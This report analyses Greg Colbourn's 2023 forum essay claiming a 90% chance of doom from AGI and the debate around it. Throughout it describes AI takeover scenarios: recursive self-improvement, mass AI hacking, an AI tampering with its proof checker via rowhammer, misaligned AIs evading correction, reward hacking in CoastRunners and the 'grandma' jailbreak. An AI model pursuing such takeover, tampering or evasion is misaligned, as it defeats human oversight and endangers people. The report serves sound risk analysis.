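# Greg Colbourn's "P(doom|AGI) is high: why the default outcome of AGI is doom"

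## What is the essay, and what does it claim?

*P(doom|AGI) is high* is an essay of about a thousand words by Greg Colbourn, who founded CEEALAR (originally the EA Hotel), an organisation that supports people working to reduce global catastrophic risks. He posted it on 2 May 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site for a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good. Colbourn argues that if anyone builds artificial general intelligence, everyone will probably die, and he puts the chance at about 90%.

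Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a single AI system that can do any mental task a human can do. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far more capable than all humans together. Colbourn's probability of doom is conditional on AGI, although he expects ASI to do the killing. He explained the link in a later forum exchange, where he said an AGI could take over AI research and rapidly improve its successors until they reached ASI. Forum writers call this transition "takeoff", or "foom" when it is very fast. The essay also depends on the term "alignment", which means the work of making an AI pursue the aims people want it to pursue.

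The essay appeared seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest public language model. In between, on 21 April, Colbourn (2023) posted *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, in which he asked forum users with low estimates of existential risk ("x-risk"), such as 1 to 10%, what they thought would happen in the other 90 to 99% of cases. The answers did not satisfy him. He first wrote the essay as a subsection of a longer post, "AGI rising", in which he described AGI as almost here and called for strict global limits on computing power and data. He then published the two separately, 23 minutes apart on the same morning.

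### The thesis

Colbourn lists four unsolved problems in making AI safe, and notes that methods that make progress on one or two leave the others open. He argues that a superhuman AI would find any remaining flaw, so the solutions would have to be perfect, and nobody has anything close. Disaster is therefore the default outcome unless something specific prevents it. He concludes that the burden is on AI companies to prove their products safe, that they are running a "suicide race", and that his readers should push for a global moratorium.

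The size of the probability matters to this conclusion. With a world population of 8 billion, a developer who accepts a 10% chance of doom accepts an expected loss of 800 million lives, and Colbourn allows that some company heads may be willing to do that for a 90% chance of utopia. With the odds reversed, the expected loss is 7.2 billion lives, very probably including the developer's own. A commenter on the essay advised Colbourn to argue only that the risk exceeds 10%, because this would be easier to defend and have the same practical consequences. Colbourn refused, replying that people had argued for 10% for years without changing what the companies did, and that he believed the figure was 90%.

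### A conditional probability

The vertical bar in "P(doom|AGI)" means "given". The expression stands for the probability of doom on the supposition that somebody builds AGI, and it differs from the overall probability of doom, which also depends on whether anybody does:

P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom|AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(doom|no AGI)

If a reader accepts Colbourn's 90% and puts the chance that anyone ever builds AGI at 50%, the first term is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. If a treaty cut the chance of AGI to 10%, that term would fall to 9%, while P(doom|AGI) would stay the same. So Colbourn could tell a commenter that he was "reasonably optimistic" about human survival, because he thought people could still decide not to build AGI.

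The essay gives no date for AGI, though the date ought to affect its 90% figure, since AGI built after forty years of successful safety research should be safer than AGI built next year. Colbourn seems to have AGI in the near future in mind. He writes that researchers need more time, and when a commenter reasoned about 20 years of preparation, he called the 20 years a red herring because there might be two or fewer. So the 90% is best read as an estimate for AGI built soon, with roughly the methods of 2023. He also considers the possibility that alignment is impossible, in which case more time would only let researchers establish that.

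### The remaining 10%

Colbourn bases the 90% on judgement and gives no calculation. In a footnote, he attributes nearly all of the other 10% to what he calls "exotic exogenous factors". One is the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our world is a computer simulation, whose operators might presumably step in. Another is moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist, which a superintelligence might discover and respect. He also lists consciousness, and the possibility that the aliens some people meet on the drug DMT are real. He does not think anyone should rely on any of these.

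The mention of consciousness goes back to the April discussion, where Colbourn passed on the physicist Max Tegmark's speculation that neural networks in which signals loop back might be conscious. Colbourn added that a conscious AI might suffer and hate its makers for it. Even so, he thought the idea offered more of a way out than anything else he had seen.

Colbourn therefore assigns almost no probability to the ordinary reasons for survival, such as researchers solving alignment in time or AI systems turning out fairly harmless. If those reasons together account for one of the ten percentage points he gives to survival, his estimate of failure is closer to 99% than 90% on the question his critics mostly argue about, which is whether people can make AGI safe.

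### Three meanings of "doom"

In another footnote, Colbourn gives three definitions of "doom". The first is a formal definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, that most of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. Colbourn himself pretty much thinks of doom as everyone being killed, with roughly zero value left. For readers who doubt a very fast takeoff, he suggests a global catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population and ends civilisation as we know it. This report calls these definitions lost potential, extinction and collapse.

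Extinction, as Colbourn describes it, includes both lost potential and collapse, so it can't be more likely than either of them. Lost potential and collapse can each happen without the other. If AI systems permanently ruled a comfortable but powerless humanity, on many views most of humanity's potential would be lost, even if nobody had died. If a catastrophe killed a fifth of humanity and brought down every modern state, civilization would have collapsed, but the survivors might rebuild within a few centuries and lose little of the long-term future. Someone who gives 8% to extinction and a further 25% to permanent AI rule over living humans has a P(doom) of 8% if doom means only extinction, and 33% if it includes both.

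Matthew Barnett, who answered the April question at length, put the probability of doom in the single digits if doom means that AIs suddenly take over and quickly kill everyone. He gave a higher figure if it means human extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods. He thought the most likely future was one in which AIs gradually take over every job, including management, and have effective control of the world. Humans would retire on a large welfare state, most of them richer than people in 2023. Colbourn replied that small flaws in the AIs' values could still erase nearly all the value of such a future, and that this would count as an existential catastrophe even without a sudden extinction.

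That reply uses "doom" to mean lost potential, but two months earlier, in the same discussion, he had told another user that by doom he meant "there are no humans left". He widened the word again in 2024, when he classed a future in which AIs keep humans as pets as an existential catastrophe by other means. Under the essay, he also counted the world of the economist Robin Hanson's *Age of Em* as "a kind of doom". In that world, copies of a few highly productive human minds do the work and most humans do not exist. The choice of definition makes little difference to Colbourn's own estimate, since he expects extinction, but it matters for many of the people he argues with. A critic who gives extinction a 5% chance may be much closer to him on the chance of lost potential than that figure suggests.

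### The contest and the forum's response

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker in AI safety now called Coefficient Giving, launched an AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023. It wanted new considerations that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Colbourn entered his essay on 31 May, the day of the deadline, as a PDF with "a few additions and edits". The forum post begins with a note directing readers to the PDF as the most recent version.

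Colbourn's essay did not win the contest. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and six winners, which shared $225,000. Most of the winning entries argued for less worry. David Wheaton, for example, put the chance that an AI will by default feign good behaviour to escape correction at under 1%, and Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of a forecasting tournament on existential risk, and called the results the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, so its forecasts predate both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

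The result is weak evidence against Colbourn. When a forum user, Chris Leong, suggested that Open Philanthropy must now be less worried, Schukraft answered that the winning essays had not changed the judges' views much as a group. The judges had wanted the best challenges to their existing view, so the winners were naturally more sceptical than the judges. But an essay could also have challenged that view from the other side. Before the contest, the panelists' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%, all well below 90%. Colbourn commented under the announcement on 2 October 2023 and linked to his essay again.

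The essay had a cool reception on the forum from the start. Posts there earn points from readers' votes, and by March 2025 Colbourn's essay had 13 points and 28 comments, while "AGI rising" had 68 points. The EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page, which collects posts connected with the contest, lists a few other pessimistic pieces with 1, 4 and 5 points, while Ted Sanders's argument that transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely has 98. Readers seem to have objected more to the essay's argument, or its title, than to its alarm, since "AGI rising" was at least as alarming and Geoffrey Miller's post on a moral backlash against AI, which was also unfriendly to the industry, had 145 points. Colbourn suspected that people were voting the essay down unread and thought of renaming it "Why the most likely outcome of AGI is doom". He also conceded that it needed a rewrite,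 after one commenter complained that they couldn't tell what the arguments were meant to be.

### How unusual is 90%?

Colbourn reports that many effective altruists who take the risk seriously put P(doom|AGI) between 1 and 10%. He describes two camps among alignment researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky represents the camp that expects a very high probability of doom and a fast takeoff. Paul Christiano represents a more moderate camp, and he puts doom at about 50% and expects a couple of years between AGI and ASI. Colbourn does not say which meaning of doom Christiano's 50% refers to. Several people who answered Colbourn's April question gave their own figures, which are in the table with the others.

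| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Colbourn | about 90% | doom given AGI, chiefly extinction |
| Pivocajs, a forum user | about 75% | doom given AGI before 2035 |
| Christiano, as Colbourn reports | about 50% | doom, reading not stated |
| Open Philanthropy's contest panel | about 5% to 50% | existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070 |
| Jeroen Willems | roughly 40% | humanity dying because of AI this century |
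| Evan R. Murphy | under 20% | catastrophic misalignment, if a cautious company builds the first AGI and stops others from following |
| Many effective altruists, as Colbourn reports | 1% to 10% | doom given AGI |
| Barnett | single digits | a sudden AI takeover that quickly kills everyone |

These people volunteered their answers on one forum in 2023, so the table is not a survey of expert opinion, and its rows measure different events. The estimates differ partly because people attach different conditions to them. Murphy's estimate rises above 50%, perhaps to between 75 and 90%, if a less cautious developer overtakes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, or if the first of them to build AGI cannot keep others from building it too. Under either condition, Murphy's estimate is close to Colbourn's.

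Another respondent, David Johnston, multiplied three probabilities: 99% that people make at least a commonsense investment in keeping AI controllable, 65% that no sudden change breaks their methods, and 70% that politics then produces an acceptable outcome. The product is a 45% chance of an acceptable outcome. Johnston raised this to account for worlds where the problem is harder and people invest more, and warned against taking the numbers too seriously. An estimate built this way can end up near Christiano's. To reach Colbourn's 10% without changing the other two factors, Johnston would have had to cut the second from 65% to about 14%.

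Colbourn says people give low estimates because they don't know how hard alignment is, are thinking wishfully, or want to sound respectable. He offers no evidence about anyone's motives. A forum user named titotal, who had spent much of their free time writing technical arguments that AI risk is overestimated, found the suggestion annoying and replied, "I just legitimately think you're wrong". In the essay, Colbourn had offered up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that P(doom|AGI) is 10% or less. He later commented that no reply had satisfied him and that the offer was still open.

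## Does the argument for doom by default hold?

Colbourn does not number his premises. Laid out in steps, the case in *P(doom|AGI) is high* runs roughly like this:

1. Making AI safe involves four problems: outer alignment, inner alignment, misuse and multi-agent coordination. Nobody has solved any of them.
2. Once AI is superhuman, the solution to each problem must have no gaps, because a superhuman AI will find any gap.
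3. A gap in any one of the four solutions leads to doom.
4. People will not close every gap before somebody builds superhuman AI.
5. So doom is the default outcome of building AGI.

Outer alignment means giving an AI a goal that matches what people want. A company that trains a system to win users' approval has failed at this if flattery wins more approval than honesty. Inner alignment means making sure the trained system pursues the goal it was given rather than another it picked up in training. Misuse is a danger even if both succeed, because the owner of an obedient AI may want mass death. Multi-agent coordination means keeping many AIs and their owners from causing a catastrophe through conflict or competition.

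In *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, a restatement from later in 2023, Colbourn calls these "4 disjunctive paths to doom". The argument is disjunctive if any one of these failures is enough for doom, and conjunctive if several things must all happen.

### Are the problems unsolved?

Colbourn's critics mostly grant the first premise, and he points out that nobody claims to have a scalable solution to any of the four problems. His supporting evidence is uneven. He takes the field's slow progress as a sign that alignment is hard, and says in the comments that the problem has been open for about 20 years. But he concedes in a footnote that some people think nobody has really tried to solve it. If they are right, slow progress is weaker evidence, because a small field would make slow progress even on an easy problem.

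He also writes that OpenAI "brags about a 29% improvement in alignment" in its GPT-4 announcement. In its GPT-4 system card, a document on the model's safety, OpenAI reported only that GPT-4 followed company policy 29% more often when responding to sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm. Morrison Foerster's *GPT-4 Release*, a law firm's briefing, explains that the comparison is with the older GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 had followed the policy on half of these requests, GPT-4 would have followed it on about 65%. The figure doesn't measure what GPT-4 would do with more power. OpenAI also reported that the model's tendency to answer requests for disallowed content had fallen by 82%. Colbourn could reply that this is still far from perfect.

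The "grandma" trick supports his argument better. Users got a chatbot to give them a recipe for napalm by asking for it as a grandmother's bedtime story. Colbourn argues that such a model is safe only because it is weak, and that everyone would see how poor its alignment was if the same request led to napalm being made. He adds that one newer defence stops only about 90% of these tricks. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

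Some developers hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. Colbourn objects that they would need a sufficiently aligned AI to start with, and calls this an "infinite, error-prone, regress". Max Tegmark's answer is to have a superintelligence prove that its plans are safe and to check the proof with a program he trusts. Colbourn asks what would stop the AI from tampering with the checker's output, for example through rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

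One commenter thought the first AIs needn't be aligned. They might want to take over but lack the influence to do it, and meanwhile do useful safety work because their trainers reward it. Colbourn asked how anyone could trust their output, or know that an AI rewarded for finding bugs had found them all. The commenter agreed that the plan was not safe and defended it only as a plausible way to avoid catastrophe. Colbourn's objection does rule out a guarantee of safety. But checking work is often easier than producing it, so people can sometimes use results from a source they don't trust. Developers still plan to use AI for safety work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful systems, and considers it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030.

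To argue that alignment may have no solution, Colbourn quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that "lower level intelligence cannot indefinitely control higher level intelligence", and mentions ongoing work on impossibility proofs. He admits that this is far from a consensus view. Yampolskiy's claim is about control, whereas many alignment researchers hope to build an AI that shares people's aims and so has no reason to resist them. An accepted proof would settle the first premise, but not whether every failure kills everyone. Colbourn allows for this in a footnote to the restatement, saying that imperfect alignment, or an ASI with limited powers, might still be possible.

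### How much depends on gaps being fatal?

The formula below, added here as an illustration, separates two things that Colbourn's argument runs together. Suppose that each problem stays unsolved with probability f, that an unsolved problem kills everyone with probability d, and that the four are independent. Humanity survives any one problem with probability 1 − f × d, and has to survive all four:

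P(doom|AGI) = 1 − (1 − f × d)⁴

| Chance that a failure kills everyone (d) | Doom if f = 0.9 | Doom if f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 10% |

The formula gives f and d equal weight, but most critics accept a high f, so the dispute is about d and the conclusion depends on the third premise. With f at 0.9, a d of about 0.49 is enough to produce Colbourn's 90%, so he doesn't need that premise in its absolute form. A sceptic who accepts the same f needs a d of about 0.03 to get down to 10%.

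The result also depends on the four problems being independent. If one common cause decided all four, so that either all of them proved fatal or none did, the probability of doom would be f × d. For f = 0.9 and d = 0.2 that is 18%, compared with 55% if they are independent. Some connection seems likely, because the same few companies face all four problems under the same deadlines, and a well-aligned AI could help prevent misuse. Solving one problem can also worsen another. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly is less likely to pursue its own goals but more useful to a terrorist. If the four fatal outcomes never overlapped, their probabilities would add up to 72%.

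Violet Hour, a pseudonymous forum user, made the same objection in words. To argue disjunctively, Colbourn would have to show for each of the four problems that failing to solve it makes doom likely even if people solve the other three. Violet Hour thought he had not shown this for any of them. Colbourn replied that none of the four was anywhere near solved and that a critic has to defeat all of them. His reply supports a high f but doesn't address Violet Hour's objection, which was about d.

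The gap in the argument is widest for misuse and multi-agent coordination. Someone who used AI to start a pandemic might kill a very large number of people but not everyone, especially if others had equally capable AIs for defence. A reader who counts the collapse of civilisation as doom should use a higher d here than one who counts only extinction.

Colbourn had asked in April whether people could survive imperfect alignment, and he answers in a footnote to the restatement. Parents never pass on their values perfectly and humanity carries on regardless, but he thinks the comparison with AI fails for three reasons. The imbalance of power would be massive, a fast-thinking AI would have a lot of subjective time in which accidents could happen, and the first AI to get ahead would probably end up in sole control. These are good reasons to worry more about an AI's flaws than about a child's.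 But the last depends on a fast takeoff, and Colbourn ends the footnote by conceding that a flawed AI might leave people a small part of the cosmos, such as the Earth. If it did, nobody would need to die. Violet Hour quotes Paul Christiano making a similar point, that there are many plausible ways for an AI to care a little about the civilisation that created it.

### Carlsmith's conjunctive estimate

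The best-known calculation on the other side is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which he posted on the forum in 2021 while he was a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build highly capable AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
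| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The 5% looks further from Colbourn's estimate than it is because it allows for the chance that nobody can build such AI by 2070. Without the first step the product is about 8%, and without the first two it is about 10%. For the product of the remaining four steps to reach 90%, they would have to average 97%.

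Colbourn objected that Carlsmith assumes "we're fine by default" and then lists what would have to go wrong. This is partly fair. People hesitate to put any single step above 90%, so multiplying the steps in a long list tends to give a low probability of doom. The same habit can also raise the estimate. Someone who lists four conditions for survival and gives each 80% ends up with a 59% chance of doom. Carlsmith's list also covers only AI that seeks power, and leaves out catastrophes that people cause deliberately.

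A conjunctive calculation doesn't have to assume that things go well, because its steps can be given high probabilities. If Colbourn set Carlsmith's third and fourth steps to 100%, assuming that alignment is hard and that dangerous systems get deployed, the last two steps would still limit the answer to 38%. To get a higher answer, he would have to argue that people could not contain the damage. The same applies to other estimates of this kind. *The basic case for doom*, for example, gives its four premises probabilities of 50%, 60%, 30% and 70% and arrives at about 6%.

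Colbourn preferred a framing that Violet Hour had drawn from Nate Soares's review of Carlsmith's report. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. In this framing, humanity dies if it has less than 20 years to prepare, if alignment is not "pretty easy", or if the research culture isn't competent. Violet Hour answered that each condition must then be enough by itself. This would mean that a competent field working on a fairly easy problem would probably fail just because it had less than 20 years, and Violet Hour saw no reason to believe that without already expecting doom. Colbourn's point that there might be only two years weakens this answer, but while a short deadline makes failure more likely, it doesn't make failure fatal.

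### Murphy's law and the small target

Colbourn bases his second premise on a security mindset, the habit of assuming that someone will find and exploit any flaw in a system. He equates this with Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. A commenter objected that this rule is useful for preventing failures but poor for predicting them. Engineers design bridges as if any bolt might fail, yet most bridges stay up. Colbourn replied that the law becomes more accurate as the intelligence gap between people and the AI grows.

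The commenter then accepted the claim that a powerful misaligned AI will exploit any flaw in the safeguards around it, but saw no reason to believe that any training method that could produce a misaligned AI will produce one. Colbourn said the first claim was enough, because an AI is always misaligned to start with and the aligned goals are a tiny pocket in a vast space of possible ones. He borrowed Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a lottery ticket, which can either win or lose, though the odds aren't even.

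The commenter answered that developers aim at the target rather than drawing goals at random. This seems right. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange metal and fuel would fly, yet aircraft are common. Colbourn's stronger point is that engineers crashed a lot of early aircraft, whereas people have to get a transformative AI right on the first try. The commenter replied that an early system can be misaligned and harmless because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, and that alignment becomes essential only when a system could take power if it tried. Colbourn thought early failures were a bad sign in themselves. OpenAI had spent six months trying to align GPT-4, failed, and released it anyway, so he saw no reason to trust the company with a stronger model. Whether he is right depends on how well lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones, and he offers no evidence that they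 don't.

Another commenter suggested a milder version of Colbourn's opening claim: people cannot currently ensure that any given AI is safe. Colbourn accepted this, perhaps with "100% safe" in place of "safe". The milder claim is much easier to defend than the original, but it doesn't support a 90% probability of doom. Most surgical patients survive even though nobody can ensure that a given operation is 100% safe.

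### Does an AI have to be an adversary?

Security engineers assume the worst because they have opponents. A third commenter thought developers could plausibly train AIs in ways that mostly avoid making them opponents. Colbourn answered that he wasn't really thinking of malice. He compared a misaligned AI to a super-powered computer virus that gets through every unpatched hole and kills people as collateral damage. He used the word "adversary" only for humans who might use AI maliciously.

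The virus comparison leaves open the main question of why a superintelligence would be misaligned, because a virus spreads only if someone has written it to spread. In the dialogue in *Where does adversarial pressure come from*, a pessimist warns that a superintelligence will put every safety measure under enormous pressure. The sceptic agrees that a misaligned one would, but asks why people would have a misaligned one in the first place. Good behaviour in current systems doesn't settle the matter for everyone. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but still expresses strong worry about later ones.

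Experience with trained systems offers some support to each side. When OpenAI trained an AI in 2016 to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, it rewarded points instead of finishing the race, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same targets. Training can therefore produce behaviour that nobody intended. But OpenAI also reported an 82% fall in GPT-4's answers to requests for disallowed content, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce the gap between intended and actual behaviour, although the remaining failures mean that GPT-4 would not meet Colbourn's standard. Such results help to estimate how often training goes wrong, but not how often a failure in a superhuman system would be fatal, since Colbourn, too, would expect people to survive the failures of weaker systems.

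### Who has to make the detailed argument?

Violet Hour called Colbourn's $1,000 offer to sceptics "an isolated demand for rigor", meaning a standard that he applied only to the other side. Violet Hour put the probability of doom above 10% but knew of no detailed technical argument for a figure that high either. Colbourn replied that his essay was only about a thousand words long and invited a rebuttal of the same length. He did offer one writer the full $1,000 to finish a draft, though the draft had not lowered his estimate of doom much.

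Colbourn's demand makes more sense as a rule for companies than for forecasters. It is reasonable to ask a company to prove that its product is safe before selling it. If the company can't, that may justify stopping the sale, but it doesn't show that the chance of disaster is 90%.

Forecasters without a detailed argument often start from base rates, which measure how often similar things have happened before. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023), a winning entry in the contest that Colbourn lost, collects base rates for superhuman AI. When a newly capable species or genus appears, about 7% of the others die out on average, with wide variation between cases. Humanity's record of surviving its own threatening inventions suggests a risk of about 4% for the next one. Known extinction threats such as asteroids give far lower figures. Combining these and other classes in different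 ways, Freitas-Groff got average probabilities between 0.03% and 4% that AGI causes human extinction by 2070, with extremes of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The averages for the share of human resources that AGI would come to control were much higher, at 16% to 26%.

A commenter suggested that other human species, which lived much as *Homo sapiens* did, would make a closer comparison. Freitas-Groff had found that perhaps one of about 18 species in the genus died out because of *Homo sapiens*, which is close to the figure for species in general.

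Colbourn answered in February 2024 that such numbers could create a false sense of security. He found the report's own caveats about its comparisons overpowering, including that an AGI, unlike an asteroid, would act on goals. He wrote that an AGI would also threaten all carbon-based life and might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to keep its machinery from corroding. Freitas-Groff agreed that base rates were only a starting point and had higher final estimates. But to move from 4% to 90%, a reader needs evidence about 216 times as likely in a world where AGI kills everyone as in one where it doesn't. The lack of a precedent for AGI is a reason to trust the base rates less, but it doesn't particularly support a figure as high as 90%.

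## How is AGI supposed to kill everyone, and how has that story fared?

Colbourn doesn't explain in *P(doom|AGI) is high* how AGI would kill anyone. He does so in the companion post, *AGI rising* (2023), in a "short argument" of four steps:

1. Somebody builds the next generation of foundation model, the type of large general-purpose model that GPT-4 is. Colbourn calls it NextAI. Either academics use GPT-4 to find more efficient designs, or Google DeepMind simply builds it.
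2. Enthusiasts connect NextAI to planning software, to plugins that let it operate other programs, and to AutoGPT, a tool that lets a language model set itself tasks and work through them. People and machine together produce a successor, NextAI2, perhaps within weeks.
3. NextAI2 produces NextAI3 in days, and NextAI3 produces NextAI4 in hours. Colbourn puts question marks after both times. By this point only the machines are steering development.
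4. Nobody has solved alignment in time. Humanity loses control, and all sentient life dies.

Colbourn explains the last step least. He lists hacking of networked machinery and weapons systems, social persuasion, robotics and biotechnology as ways for an AI to "break out into the physical world", but doesn't develop any of them. He considers the objection that changing the physical world takes many rounds of design and error correction. He answers that humans manage it, so an AI could too, and quickly. The human example supports the claim that an AI could do it, but not that it could do it quickly, since experiments and construction take time however fast the designer thinks.

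Here too, Colbourn pictures the AI as a computer virus without malice that nobody can remove and that eventually spreads into the physical world. In a 2024 reply, he added that people would die because they could not survive the conditions in which an AI runs best.

Colbourn also gives a milder version for readers who doubt that new models would follow one another so quickly. Companies such as Palantir, which supplies AI software to armed forces, seemed eager to put AI into critical systems. NextAI or NextAI2 might gain enough power that way for people to lose control of the future, without any further generations of models.

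### Would computing power or data run out?

Colbourn expected critics to say that the process would stall for lack of hardware or training data, and he answers with rough arithmetic. Training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ operations over four to seven months, or roughly 10⁷ seconds:

10²⁵ operations ÷ 10⁷ seconds = 10¹⁸ operations per second

He thought the world probably had enough chips for 100 times this speed, at a cost of about $10 billion, which large technology companies and many governments could afford. NextAI and its human helpers could also raise the money themselves, as cryptocurrency projects do, or hack into other people's computers.

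A single site has since come close to that factor of 100. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Lee expected another site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, to more than double this by the end of 2026. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, puts Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the most of any known AI data center. However, the largest sites take about two years to build, which is too slow for an AI that wants a successor next week. Colbourn was relying on chips that already existed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* partly supports him, because a lot of hardware does lie outside the leading companies, but an AI would still have to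 get access to it and make scattered machines work together.

Colbourn suggested collecting training data through phone microphones. Three billion Android phones each recording 3,300 words a day would collect about 10¹³ words daily, ten times the roughly 10¹² words he attributes to GPT-4's training set. A hundred days of recording would produce 1,000 times as many words as that set. He admits that speech may be lower in quality than text, and it probably is for this purpose, because everyday conversation contains little mathematics or code.

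Developers found better data than raw web pages. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes a shift to heavily processed and often synthetic (AI-generated) text. Colbourn had mentioned synthetic data as a fallback, and he was right that a shortage of web text would not stop progress soon. A shortage may still slow progress later. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, estimates that the largest models of 2028 will need 4.5 times as much data as developers will have.

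In October 2023, in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, Colbourn turned the argument into a projection of effective compute, which is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. He put annual growth at 4.2-fold for raw compute and 2.5-fold for software efficiency, or 10.5-fold together. At that rate, effective compute would grow from 10²⁵ operations in 2022 to about 10²⁸ in 2025 and 10³¹ in 2028. He thought a model in that range would probably be AGI.

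The projection for raw computing power was close. It implies a training run of about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and the largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The software projection is much harder to check. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The table applies those rates from 2022 to 2025, but Ho thinks progress may have been slower before the recent growth of post-training, which is the further training a model gets after its first pass through its data.

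| | Raw operations, 2025 | Software gain per year | Effective compute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colbourn's projection | 7 × 10²⁶ | 2.5× | 1 × 10²⁸ |
| Grok 4, low end of Ho's range | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2× | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Grok 4, Ho's best guess | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10× | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| Grok 4, high end of Ho's range | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50× | 6 × 10³¹ |

By Ho's best guess, developers were well inside Colbourn's AGI range in 2025, but in January 2026 Colbourn was still writing about AGI as a future event. Either the threshold was too low or effective compute is a poor guide to when AGI arrives.

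He also thought Google might have a cluster by 2025 that could perform 10²⁸ raw operations in four months, 20 times the Grok 4 run. Growth has not been smooth either. Each GPT model had been about 100 times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue that pattern. OpenAI instead trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 and focused more on post-training.

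### Objections to the first and last steps

Colbourn linked to two papers to support the claim that academics would use GPT-4 to build more efficient AI. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, read both and saw no way to get from that work to designing large language models. In one, researchers had GPT-4 search for neural network designs on very small image datasets, and its gains were about the same as those from existing search methods. In the other, they combined GPT-4 with a classical planner, a type of program that dates from the 1970s, to solve puzzles such as rearranging piles of blocks.

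Colbourn called the design search a proof of concept and asked what would happen when somebody scaled it up. "Probably nothing, honestly," the commenter replied, because the differences between methods on these tests looked like noise. The commenter was right about the papers, which give almost no support to a timeline of weeks. AI did later help with AI research, as Colbourn expected, but that help came from much stronger models and mostly inside the companies that build them, rather than among the academics and hobbyists in his story.

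The forum user titotal argued that conquering the world is very hard, that conquering it from nothing is harder, and that an AI would have to do it while its enemies could inspect its "brain" throughout. Colbourn answered that this access is nearly useless because researchers understand so little of what goes on inside these models. Another commenter thought this went too far, arguing that live recordings from an enemy general's brain would be useful to an army even though neuroscience is full of unsolved problems.

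Colbourn argued mainly that doom doesn't require a near-omnipotent AI. Hackers of roughly human ability, "copied a million times, and sped up a million times", could destroy civilisation. That would equal the work of 10¹² people. If one H100 chip could run 1,000 copies at human speed, a guess made only for illustration, Colossus 2 could run 1.5 billion, less than a five-hundredth of that workforce. A billion hackers who never sleep would still be far more than human defenders could handle alone. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided, though the network had no active defenders.

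So the hackers look more plausible than they did in 2023, but even if they ended civilisation, some people would probably survive. Another commenter argued that an AI could cause extinction without conquering anything. It could disrupt societies so badly, for instance through mass propaganda, that existing tensions led people to wipe each other out with the weapons they already have. This is possible, but several more things would have to go wrong after the AI acted.

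titotal also pointed out that other countries contain North Korea by conventional means, and thought they could do the same to an AI that had to gather resources before it attacked. Colbourn replied that North Korean hackers have stolen billions of dollars all the same, and asked titotal to imagine a million times as many of them. A defender with equally capable AI would be in a better position than the targets of those thefts. Pivocajs, who put doom at about 75%, left room for survival partly for this reason. An AI that could overwhelm the civilization of 2023 might not overwhelm a later one that had been using strong AI for years.

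### Futures without a sudden takeover

In the April 2023 thread, Colbourn had asked for detailed stories in which things go right. Matthew Barnett's was the fullest. Its ten steps, slightly condensed, are:

1. AI improves without any general jump much larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.
2. Researchers therefore know roughly what the next systems will be able to do, and how they could be dangerous.
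3. Before AI could take over, politicians pass laws that let governments monitor computing power and software.
4. Companies spend billions of dollars on safety to pass government audits and win public trust.
5. People give AI important management roles only once they are comfortable with it.
6. Training on good behaviour mostly produces friendly AI, because being good is usually simpler to learn than lying.
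7. Some misalignment gets past the audits, but it is slight, and most AIs have no interest in killing everyone.
8. Competition pushes people to automate nearly every job, which gives AIs effective control of the world.
9. Wages fall to near zero, and a large welfare state supports people who own no capital.
10. History goes on with AIs in charge.

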